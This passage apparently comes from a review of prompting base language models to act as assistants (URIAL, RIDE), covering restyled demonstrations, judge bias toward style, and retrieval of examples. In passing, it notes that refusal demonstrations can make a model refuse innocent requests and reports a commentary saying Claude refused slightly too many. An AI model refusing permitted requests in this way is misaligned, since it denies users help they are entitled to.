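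The Chinese company 01.AI has also done something similar. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the last stage of pre-training for its Yi-Lightning model covered 12.5% of all tokens and introduced an early form of instruction tuning. Many developers disclose less, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. It uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. Such text could therefore have raised Mistral's score of 6.5, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

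Even a small amount of instruction data in a base model's training may matter. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which making about 1% of the training samples instruction data significantly reduced the instruction tuning needed later. Because those studies concern later tuning rather than prompts, they only indirectly support the idea that instruction data improves a base model's answers to bare queries. A direct test would train two otherwise identical base models, one with instruction data and one without, and compare those answers.

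For now, some clues come from how base models behave with and without a template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested several of them on 500 mathematics questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output tried to answer or just continued the text. Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, so the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". Both it and Llama-3.1-8B tried to answer more often with a suitable template.

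A prompt that helps one base model answer can make another fail. Demonstrations hurt the Qwen models that specialise in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five tests with the bare question and 23.8 with four worked examples. With the template from DeepSeek's R1 project, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model averaged 0.0.

A base model that has read instructions may still not know a particular chat format. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given prompts in Qwen's chat format. The suggested reason is that the model had not learned what the format's special tokens mean. The researchers had to use plain text with the word "Question:" instead.

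The newest base models still benefit from help with format. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models, including ones from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. They added a simple system prompt and software that accepted less strictly formatted tool calls. The average success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6% on BFCL, a test of calling functions, and from 6.3% to 9.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On ACEBench, where the rate was already 44.2%, it fell to 42.6%. The same additions lowered the scores of the tuned versions, much as URIAL lowered the scores of Mistral's tuned model.

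## Which features of style change which qualities of the answers?

URIAL's restyling changes length, tone and structure at once, and one of its answers is a refusal. To find out what each of these features does, Hua and colleagues rewrote demonstrations in one style at a time. They used the results to build their own prompts, named RIDE (Restyled In-context-learning Demonstration Exemplars).

### Value impact

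Hua and colleagues calculate value impact, the average change in score from adding one demonstration to the prompt, separately for each of the six just-eval-instruct qualities. GPT-4o is the judge:

$$\text{value impact}(c, v) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(P(q,c)) - v(P(q))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the demonstration, $v$ is the judge's score for one quality, $Q$ is the set of queries, $P(q)$ is the model's answer to query $q$ alone, and $P(q,c)$ is its answer with the demonstration.

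Suppose the answers to three queries score 2, 3 and 2 for depth without the demonstration, and 4, 3 and 3 with it. The changes are 2, 0 and 1, so the demonstration's value impact on depth is 1. Hua and colleagues also report the average of a demonstration's six value impacts.

They used 50 queries from just-eval-instruct for this and kept the rest for later tests. The sample is small enough that a single answer scoring one point higher raises the value impact by 0.02. If the sample had the same mix as the whole benchmark, the safety figures depend on answers to only about ten malicious queries.

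### Five demonstrations and four features

The candidate demonstrations came from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and from SORRY-Bench. For each quality, Hua and colleagues examined the demonstration with the highest value impact to find what made it effective.

| Demonstration | Highest value impact | Feature they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven numbered steps for making coffee in a French press | Helpfulness (0.52) and clarity (0.85) | Step-by-step structure |
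| An answer that can't explain how to refuse one website's cookies, but describes the browser settings | Factuality (1.11) | Refusal with useful information |
| A formal letter to a landlord about a broken window | Depth (0.60) | Length |
| A list of ten bands, with a friendly opening and close | Engagement (0.48) | Human-like tone; introduction, list and closing line |
| A refusal to write insults about a classmate, with advice on the conflict | Safety (1.95) | Refusal with useful information |

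This gave them four features: length, a human-like tone, a three-part structure (introduction, list, summary), and refusal that still offers useful information.

The table is useful for forming hypotheses but is weak evidence for them, because the demonstrations also differ in subject. The coffee answer's value impact on depth was 0.59, 0.01 below the letter's, so the case for length depends on a difference of half a point on one query. The best demonstration for one quality could also harm another. The cookie answer lowered engagement by 1.18 points, and the letter lowered clarity by 0.67.

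### Rewriting one feature at a time

The restyling experiment is a better test because it compares different versions of the same demonstrations. GPT-4o rewrote the 20 ordinary demonstrations from UltraChat. In one version it changed length, tone and structure together, and in the others it changed only one of the three. The table shows the average value impact of each version.

| | As found | Three-part | Lengthy | Human-like | Combined |
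|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | -0.42 | 0.42 | -0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | -0.56 | -1.63 | -1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | -0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average of the six | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Each feature mostly affected the quality one would expect. Among the single features, the three-part structure improved clarity the most, only length raised depth, and only a human-like tone raised engagement. The three-part version has the same average score as the original because its gains in helpfulness, factuality and clarity offset its losses in depth and engagement.

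The combined style scored much higher on engagement than its separate features would suggest. Relative to the original answers, the three-part structure lowered engagement by 1.07 points, length lowered it by 0.91, and a human-like tone raised it by 1.31. If these effects added up, the combined style would have lowered engagement by 0.67, but engagement rose by 1.88. Perhaps the judge rates a long, structured answer as dull unless it is also friendly.

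GPT-4o may also have copied URIAL's style as a whole when it wrote the combined answers, adding something that none of the single-feature answers had. The prompt for the combined style included a model answer about deep-frying a turkey, which is also the subject of a demonstration in one version of URIAL. That answer has a greeting, numbered steps that each have a topic and a colon, and a closing reminder about safety.

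The rewriting also changed more than style. Hua and colleagues describe it as a causal intervention and write the effect of a target style $s_t$ compared with another style $s_o$ as

$$\text{ATE}(s_t, s_o) = E[A \mid do(S = s_t)] - E[A \mid do(S = s_o)]$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, $A$ is the alignment score, and $do(S = s)$ means setting the style to $s$ while the content stays fixed. However, the restyling also changed the content. The original coffee answer calls for water just below boiling, and the restyled one adds a temperature of 93°C. The original answer about the taste of durian is a short paragraph that begins by disclaiming any personal experience, while the restyled one has five numbered points and adds comparisons to custard, almond and vanilla.

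Every kind of rewriting raised helpfulness by at least 0.93 points and factuality by at least 0.41. This may be simply because GPT-4o wrote better answers than the ones it received. Having GPT-4o rewrite the answers without asking for a particular style would have helped test this, but the experiment did not include that control.

### Is a refusal a matter of style?

GPT-4o also rewrote the 20 SORRY-Bench demonstrations in each of these styles and in the refusal style. The second column below averages the five qualities other than safety.

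| Style of the safety demonstrations | Other five qualities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 0.51 | 1.93 |
| Three-part | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Lengthy | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Human-like | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Combined | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 0.53 | 2.19 |

Every style except refusal removed most of the safety benefit, probably because GPT-4o, when told to write a detailed list, often produced one without an explicit refusal. A change of tone or layout should not have reduced safety this much if the rewritten answers had still clearly declined the request. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in URIAL, where replacing a refusal with general advice sharply lowered the safety scores of small models.

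The decision to refuse is therefore better understood as content, because it determines what the user gets, and Hua and colleagues define style as the way the information is written and organised. Whether the refusal is curt or comes with an explanation and advice is a matter of style. On this reading, the manner of refusing accounts for at most the 0.26-point difference between the refusal style and the answers as found.

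Even this small difference is doubtful. Hua and colleagues note in an appendix that SORRY-Bench contains queries but no answers, and they don't explain where the answers "as found" came from. The paper gives exactly the same refusal about the classmate as an original demonstration and as one in the refusal style, so at least some of the comparison may be between identical texts.

The combined style's low safety score is also hard to reconcile with a later result, in which one of the RIDE prompts raised safety by 1.96 points. That prompt contains the classmate demonstration in the combined style, along with two factual demonstrations. The answer in the classmate demonstration opens with a refusal, then gives eight tips for behaving well online. If many of the other 19 answers lacked a refusal, that would explain the difference.

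### Building sets of three

A full prompt needs several demonstrations, and those that do well alone may not work best together. Hua and colleagues put the factual demonstrations in the combined style and the safety demonstrations in both the combined and refusal styles. This produces 60 candidates, which can form 34,220 different sets of three. Testing every set on 50 queries would require generating about 1.7 million answers.

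They used a shortcut from Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*. That study introduced value impact to pick examples for a model that rewrites rude remarks in simulated negotiations. There, value impact measured the change in a weighted sum of the final price, whether the parties reached a deal, and how trust and the business relationship changed. The search works as follows:

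1. Rank the candidates by their average value impact and start with the best ones.
2. Replace one member of the set with the next candidate in the ranking, and measure the new set's value impact.
3. Stop trying to replace that member after several replacements in a row have made the set worse.
4. Repeat the process from the new sets, and keep the best set found.

The search saves time by assuming that demonstrations that do well alone usually do well together, so it can miss a set that does well even though each demonstration in it is mediocre alone.

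All three RIDE sets include the coffee demonstration and one about limiting the environmental damage from mining in Central and South America. The factual set adds the durian demonstration. The uniform set instead adds the classmate demonstration in the combined style, and the hybrid set adds it in the refusal style.

The sets built from random picks, which had helped less, came from five draws of 20 demonstrations per source. These draws were restyled and searched in the same way. The resulting sets had average value impacts of 1.21, 1.35 and 1.43, compared with 1.32, 1.45 and 1.53 for the RIDE sets.

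Hua and colleagues conclude that ranking the candidates is necessary, but its advantage is only about 0.10 points, compared with the 0.84 gained by restyling a single factual demonstration. The advantage might also shrink on new queries, because they measured it on the same 50 queries they had used for ranking. For someone writing a prompt by hand, these results suggest spending more time on how the answers are written than on finding the ideal questions.

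### Informative answers and safe answers

Hua and colleagues then compared the RIDE sets with URIAL on the rest of just-eval-instruct. The first column of scores shows the average of the five qualities other than safety.

| Base model and prompt | Other five qualities | Safety | Average of the six | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.10 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 240 |
| Llama-2-7B, factual set | 4.17 | 2.81 | 3.95 | 303 |
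| Llama-2-7B, uniform set | 4.05 | 4.17 | 4.07 | 267 |
| Llama-2-7B, hybrid set | 4.10 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 238 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.42 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 215 |
| Mistral-7B, factual set | 4.64 | 4.13 | 4.55 | 305 |
| Mistral-7B, uniform set | 4.56 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 289 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid set | 4.53 | 4.89 | 4.60 | 253 |
| OLMo-7B, URIAL | 3.67 | 2.70 | 3.51 | 204 |
| OLMo-7B, factual set | 3.73 | 1.79 | 3.41 | 225 |
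| OLMo-7B, uniform set | 3.68 | 2.44 | 3.47 | 201 |
| OLMo-7B, hybrid set | 3.65 | 2.69 | 3.48 | 190 |

There is a trade-off between informative and safe answers, but the gain in safety is much larger than the loss in other qualities. Using the hybrid set instead of the factual one raised safety by 0.76 to 1.64 points and lowered scores on the other five qualities by 0.07 to 0.11. The refusal demonstration in the hybrid set may not have caused this loss, since the set also has one fewer factual demonstration.

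A longer prompt has room for both general and safety demonstrations. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) kept two general demonstrations for every safety demonstration and increased the total from 3 to 12. In English, this improved scores in every category for both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and the multilingual EuroLLM.

Adding a refusal may also make a model refuse innocent requests with alarming wording, and this might lower its score on the benchmark only slightly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks for this problem, XSTest and OR-Bench, but Hua and colleagues used neither.

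Mixing styles within a prompt did no obvious harm. The hybrid set, which mixes two styles, scored slightly higher than the uniform set on the other five qualities for Llama-2-7B and slightly lower for the other two models. *SCAR* (2024) had found that a consistent answer style helps in fine-tuning, and Hua and colleagues expected it to help in prompts too.

### Does RIDE improve on URIAL?

The hybrid set's average score was 0.01 points higher than URIAL's on Llama-2-7B, 0.10 higher on Mistral-7B, and 0.03 lower on OLMo-7B. Hua and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so the Llama and OLMo results are best treated as ties. Llama-2-7B with URIAL averaged 4.33 in Lin and colleagues' original test and 4.15 in Hua and colleagues' test. The different judge and setup changed the score by 0.18 points, more than any of the gaps between the hybrid set and URIAL.

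OLMo-7B was also at a disadvantage. The RIDE prompts were too long for its 2,048-token context window, so Hua and colleagues removed random list items from the demonstrations. Long answers can be a poor use of limited space. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) found in *The ROI of Small Examples* that many short demonstrations usually beat a few long ones when the total number of tokens was fixed. However, they tested question answering with tuned models, and much of the length came from the passages that accompanied the questions.

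The factual set looks better on benchmarks that do not test safety. On AlpacaEval's instructions, scored from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, it beat URIAL by 0.09 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.22 on Mistral-7B and 0.06 on OLMo-7B. Its answers were longer on all three models, which may have influenced the judge. The paper's abstract appears to swap two benchmark names. It attributes the rise from 4.50 to 4.60 to AlpacaEval and the rise from 4.34 to 4.56 to just-eval-instruct, but the tables show the reverse.

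On MT-Bench, the factual set's overall score was 0.23 to 0.32 points higher than URIAL's on a scale from 1 to 10. For Mistral-7B, the entire gain came from second turns, where the score rose from 5.44 to 6.22. On first turns, it fell from 7.49 to 7.26.

Hua and colleagues also selected MT-Bench questions with definite answers, such as calculations, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the replies. With RIDE, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 27.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 32.5% to 42.5% on Mistral-7B and from 30% to 35% on OLMo-7B. The results for each turn are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only 20 questions. If so, RIDE's advantage is two to four correct answers out of 40 per model. Hua and colleagues credit the three-part structure with improving the models' reasoning, but this is too little evidence to establish that.

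### Other tests of single features

No published study seems to have repeated the feature-by-feature experiment on a newer base model. A few later studies each isolate one feature in other settings, and the clearest of them gives a reason to doubt RIDE's factuality scores.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested a warm tone in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 pairs of messages to be warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five assistants on them. On factual and medical questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, accuracy changed little or improved, so the training process probably did not cause the extra errors.

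In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a human-like tone raised factuality by 0.48 points. Both results can be true, because Ibrahim and colleagues changed the weights of tuned models, and empathy is a stronger quality than a conversational tone. When they asked for warmth in a system prompt instead, the harm was smaller and less consistent, and they did not test demonstrations. They also compared answers with known facts, whereas Hua and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's impression of open-ended answers, so a friendlier answer could score higher on factuality without being more accurate. The two studies agree better on safety. Warm training barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests, and a human-like tone had little effect on the safety score of factual demonstrations.

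*LittleLearner* (2026) varied how demonstrations explained the solutions to the same arithmetic problems. Some used bare equations and averaged 99 characters, while others used ordinary prose and averaged 374. The model, a small chat-tuned one, copied the length of the examples. The prose examples improved its accuracy over a prompt with no examples, and all the other formats lowered it. Length and wording changed together here too, so either could explain the benefit of prose.

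Length is particularly hard to separate from other features of style. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tried to do this by fine-tuning on a version of the training answers cut to a target length. The cuts also removed clarifying questions, expressions of uncertainty and lists, so the experiment could not attribute the change in the model's behaviour to length or style alone.

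## Do higher scores mean better answers or a judge that likes the style?

Almost every gain from restyling so far is a higher score from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the judge's instructions overlap with the qualities shown in the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues defined clarity, depth and engagement partly by structure, detail and a human tone. They also asked for these qualities in URIAL's prompt.

A model that copies a friendly, detailed list gets a higher score on those three qualities almost by definition. Bias toward style is mainly a concern for helpfulness and factuality, which should depend on an answer's content. If the judge also gives a friendly list a higher factuality score, restyling will appear to make a model more accurate when it has only changed the style of its answers.

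Two sample outputs give conflicting evidence about whether GPT-4 can judge content separately from style. When a user asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not. GPT-4 gave this answer 5 for clarity and 1 for factuality, so it distinguished clarity from truth. It did worse on a request for a murder-mystery twist, where it credited URIAL's repetitive list with ten unique ideas. It also wrote that neither the list nor the tuned model's refusal contained factual information, but gave the list 5 for factuality and the refusal 3.

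### How much style affects a judge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured this bias on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. The judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues asked it for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, then calculated how closely each criterion followed the overall score across a group of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly. These are averages for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic:

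| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall score. The same judge gave both scores, so its overall judgment of an answer may have influenced the style score. Models with better style may also have been better in other ways.

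A second experiment gives stronger evidence because Feuer and colleagues altered the answers directly. They made the same kind of change to every answer from their highest-scoring model, then had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
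| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

If a model started with a win rate of 40%, the factual errors would lower it to about 35%, and the compression would lower it to about 15%. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, for example by changing a condition that always holds into one that never does. GPT-4o-mini made the style changes and was told not to change the factual claims.

The changes were not equally severe. One wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact, while compression affects every sentence, and many users would prefer the fuller version. The sarcastic answers were meant to be obnoxious. Still, a 13% loss is small for an error in an important fact. Some of the low scores for plain demonstrations may also reflect a penalty for brevity, since their answers averaged only 87 words.

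Training on preferences can widen the gap between a judge's scores and accuracy. In one of Feuer and colleagues' comparisons, it raised a model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8 but lowered its score on tests of world knowledge from 23.6 to 21.8. Safety improved by 5.0 points and instruction following by 1.9, so the model did get better in some ways, but much less than one would conclude from the judge's score.

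Feuer and colleagues studied only one judged benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, and warn against assuming that all others have the same bias. Arena-Hard-Auto compares two answers, while just-eval-instruct grades one at a time. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at catching errors. But *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) still lists the problem among the risks of style control, citing Feuer and colleagues.

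### People like style too

Human votes show this bias too. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which runs the site, tried to separate the effects of length and Markdown formatting from the rest of an answer's quality. The ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading some of the comparisons, describes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. It also says Claude refused slightly too many requests, so formatting was probably not the only reason for the two models' positions.

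Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and emotional tone to this analysis. They caution that the data are observational. If cheerful answers also tend to be better, a statistical correction for cheerfulness may remove some real quality.

People can overlook factual errors too. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found worrying leniency towards answers with factual errors. Agreement between an LLM judge and people is therefore stronger evidence that the judge predicts what people like than that the answers are correct.

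### What URIAL's human checks establish

Lin and colleagues scored six qualities separately because they thought a single overall rating might favour longer and more polite answers. The feature-by-feature experiment in RIDE suggests that separate scoring helps. A human-like tone raised the engagement score but lowered the depth score, so the judge did not simply raise every score for a pleasant answer.

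In their first human check, people approved 94.1% of GPT-4's explanations. This is reassuring, but approving an explanation is easier than finding the errors in an answer. Someone could reasonably accept an explanation that says a list contains ten ideas without noticing that half of them are the same.

The second check found that people's choices and the GPT-based judgments agreed 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues allowed ties in their human evaluation, and in both comparisons they published, people called over 70% of pairs a tie, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have agreed with them that often. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement 87.8% is.

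Those comparisons were also between URIAL and tuned models, whose answers are usually polite and well organised too. They support the claim that people found URIAL's answers about as good as those of 2023's tuned models. They don't show whether, or by how much, people prefer answers produced with restyled demonstrations to answers produced with plain ones. A bias towards style would matter most in that comparison.

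### Does length explain RIDE's advantage?

Hua and colleagues claim that RIDE improves answers without making them longer. They base this on their AlpacaEval results, shown here for URIAL and for RIDE's factual and uniform sets:

| Base model | URIAL: score, words | Factual set: score, words | Uniform set: score, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.99, 239 | 4.08, 264 | 4.00, 265 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.34, 197 | 4.56, 277 | 4.52, 277 |
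| OLMo-7B | 3.56, 203 | 3.62, 209 | 3.61, 199 |

The paper's main argument against length as the cause of the higher scores is that the factual set beat the uniform set on Llama and Mistral with shorter answers, but the differences in length were only 1.5 words and half a word. The factual set's answers were longer than URIAL's by 10% on Llama, 41% on Mistral and 3% on OLMo. The gain in score was also largest on Mistral and smallest on OLMo. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but these figures don't rule out length as a cause.

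The OLMo results support Hua and colleagues better. On that model, the uniform set scored 0.05 points higher than URIAL with answers 4 words shorter, but a difference this small could easily be noise.

Averaging five qualities also makes it hard to see which ones improved. Hua and colleagues call this average the model's factuality, but the score for factuality itself was lower with the factual set than with URIAL on Llama (3.84 against 3.88) and OLMo (3.52 against 3.54), and higher only on Mistral (4.42 against 4.35). Depth and engagement rose on all three models. So even if GPT-4o's scores are accurate, RIDE mostly made answers more detailed and engaging than URIAL's, and hardly more factual.

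Mistral's gain on MT-Bench came entirely from open-ended categories (humanities, role-play, science and writing). Its scores stayed the same for mathematics and reasoning, and fell for coding and extracting information. This suggests a judge that rewards style, but Llama-2-7B showed a different pattern, with its mathematics score rising from 1.55 to 2.35 while its writing and humanities scores fell. Neither pattern is reliable, because each category has only ten questions. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour some styles, and they recommend human evaluation.

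Other results show that length alone does not guarantee a high score. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored higher than Llama-2-70B-chat although its answers were a third shorter. When Huang and colleagues put GPT-4's longer example answers into the prompt, Llama-2-7B's replies to ordinary queries grew from about 330 words to 530, but their depth score fell slightly, from 3.68 to 3.61. The extra words may have been repetitive. Judges seem to reward more detail up to a point, so length is at most a partial explanation for higher scores.

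### Tests that need no judge

Huang and colleagues used three tasks whose answers a program can check: factual questions, instruction following and tool use. They tested URIAL's full prompt and, for each size of Llama 2, the variant that GPT-4o had scored highest. The table gives the results for the first two tasks, where higher numbers are better.

| | Factual questions: 7B | 13B | 70B | Checkable instructions: 7B | 13B | 70B |
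|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare query | 30.72 | 36.29 | 42.22 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| URIAL | 27.48 | 30.17 | 34.29 | 20.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Variant the judge scored highest | 17.76 | 32.49 | 33.38 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
| Llama-2-chat | 18.64 | 21.83 | 29.38 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

The factual questions come from Natural Questions, whose test set has 3,610 questions. A response counts as correct if the right answer appears in its first sentence. If the question is who wrote *Emma*, a base model that writes "Jane Austen" and then rambles is marked correct, but a model that writes "Hello! Jane Austen wrote *Emma*" could be marked wrong because its first sentence is only a greeting.

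This scoring makes it hard to interpret the drop at 7B from 30.72 to 27.48 and then 17.76. Huang and colleagues conclude that alignment, whether by prompt or by tuning, reduces a model's use of its knowledge. But the two URIAL variants have the same system prompt and demonstrations, and differ only in whether Markdown symbols separate the parts. Removing those symbols is unlikely to have erased the knowledge behind a third of the answers the model had been getting right. The model may instead have started more of its replies with a greeting or an introduction, though Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

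Llama-2-chat shows a similar drop. Adding a system prompt lowered the 7B version's score from 18.64 to 10.17 without changing its weights, so this loss cannot come from knowledge that tuning erased. It could come from longer introductions or from refusals. Because a prompt alone can lower the score, URIAL's lead over Llama-2-chat is not good evidence that tuning destroys knowledge.

The test does show that GPT-4o's factuality score and this measure can move in opposite directions. On the just-eval-instruct queries, the judge scored Llama-2-7B's factuality lowest with a bare query, higher with URIAL and highest with the variant without Markdown symbols. On Natural Questions, the order was reversed. The questions were different, and the judge was right to give rambling a low score. But part of the gain in judged factuality must come from getting the model to answer at all, rather than to answer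 more accurately. A fairer test would search the first hundred words of each response for the answer, instead of the first sentence.

URIAL's styled demonstrations did not improve scores on IF-Eval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. URIAL scored lower than the bare base model at 7B and 13B, and about the same at 70B. Llama-2-chat scored far higher than both at every size.

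A greeting could also break some of these requirements, but it is probably not the main cause. IF-Eval has a looser scoring method that also checks the response with its first or last line removed, so that a greeting or friendly close doesn't count against it. By this method, the bare 7B model still met every requirement in 24.0% of prompts, compared with 17.6% for URIAL. The small models may have copied the demonstrations' format even when the user asked for something else. A rambling base model can also meet some requirements by accident, such as a minimum length, so its score may overstate how well it follows instructions.

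Tool use gave better results. Huang and colleagues tested URIAL on 100 samples from T-Eval, which breaks tool use into steps such as planning and choosing a tool. URIAL scored 28.0 at 7B, 45.5 at 13B and 46.9 at 70B, compared with 31.1, 39.8 and 41.3 for Llama-2-chat. But they did not publish a score for the bare base model, so the test doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped. The results also depended heavily on format. On T-Eval's instruction-following section, the 13B model scored 75.5 with Markdown symbols and 22.0 with ChatML.

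### Which improvements are real?

Styled demonstrations visibly change the output's tone and layout, adding greetings and numbered lists. The engagement scores and much of the gain in clarity reflect this change. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the user, and someone who wants a one-word answer may find it a nuisance.

The safety gain is real too, at least on the malicious requests in these tests. Hua and colleagues found that restyling ordinary demonstrations raised engagement scores but barely changed safety scores. Both should have risen if GPT-4o were simply rating friendly answers as safer. Changes in safety scores also correspond to visible differences in the replies. Huang and colleagues found that none of Llama-2-7B's 100 replies to malicious queries got the lowest safety score when the prompt contained URIAL's explicit refusal, compared with 32 when it contained GPT-4's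 gentler answer. However, most of the safety gain comes from the refusal itself, not its style.

Depth and helpfulness probably improve, but by less than the scores suggest. URIAL's answers are longer than those from plain demonstrations and usually contain more explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a single random example raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate compared with no example, so some of the benefit of having a demonstration remains after correcting for length. Those tests don't show whether restyling the demonstration adds to that benefit.

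There is no good evidence that restyling makes answers more accurate. GPT-4 gave URIAL's answers higher factuality scores than answers prompted by plain demonstrations, but no test with checkable answers has reproduced that gain. The evidence suggests that URIAL's prompt makes small Llama 2 models worse at following precise instructions. A direct test would give the same base model plain and restyled versions of the same demonstrations, then have people check the facts in its answers without knowing which version produced them.

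## Is it better to retrieve similar examples or keep a fixed set?

URIAL puts the same three demonstrations before every query. A retrieval system picks demonstrations for each query from a large pool, usually those whose own queries are most similar to it. Retrieval works well on many tasks with short answers. For assistant-style answers, URIAL's fixed set did better in published comparisons, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of retrieval from the effects of style and refusals.

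### How similarity retrieval works

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax off a tablecloth. The software chooses demonstrations as follows:

1. In advance, an embedding model converts every query in the pool into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Queries with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The same model converts the user's query into a vector.
3. The software calculates how similar this vector is to each one in the pool.
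4. It puts the most similar queries, together with their answers, into the prompt before the user's query.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\operatorname{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the wax query is (3, 4) and a query about wine stains is (4, 3). Their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A query about stale bread at (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0 to the wax query, so the software would pick the wine stain query.

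The search compares only queries, because the user's query has no answer yet. It therefore ignores whether an example answer is friendly, detailed or well organised.

### Why it helps on tasks with short answers

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed retrieving similar examples after noticing how much GPT-3's results depended on which examples it was given. On a sentiment test, five random sets of examples gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten most similar examples in its prompt and 31% with the ten least similar.

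The table shows their main results with two embedding models, one general and one trained further on comparing sentences. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for table descriptions, where they measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Random examples | Retrieved, general embedding | Retrieved, sentence-comparison embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 87.95 | 91.99 | 90.20 |
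| Describing a table in a sentence | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Retrieval usually helped, sometimes by more than ten points, but on TriviaQA it did so only with the second embedding model.

Sample questions suggest two reasons for the gains. Sometimes a retrieved example contains the answer. For a question about which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, one retrieved example was almost the same question, with the answer "Persian architecture". In other cases, the examples clarify what kind of answer to give. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random examples named the Library of Congress. The retrieved examples were questions about where other things came from, and two of the three answers were people. With these, GPT-3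 correctly answered Melvil Dewey.

GPT-3 did more than copy answers from the retrieved examples. It scored 40.0 on Natural Questions with those examples in its prompt, whereas returning the answer to the most similar question scored 24.0.

Classification offers another advantage, because a similar query often has the same label. Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, describe this with a simple model. Let $p_c$ be the probability that demonstration $c$ has the same label as the user's query. If these probabilities are independent and one match is enough for the right answer, the chance of success with a set $S$ is

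$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \prod_{c \in S}(1 - p_c)$$

With three demonstrations that each have a 10% chance of matching, this gives 27%. If retrieval raises each chance to 50%, it gives 87.5%.

Most requests to an assistant have no label to match, and a pool of examples will rarely contain the exact poem or advice the user wants. Similar examples can still show what form an answer should take, but they are likely to help less than they would on a trivia test.

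### Retrieval for a base model used as an assistant

Han built a pool from 9,716 opening prompts in Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He replaced the original answers with new ones from GPT-3.5-turbo, partly to make their style more consistent. He used an embedding model called Contriever to pick the demonstrations and placed the one most similar to the user's query last, next to the query.

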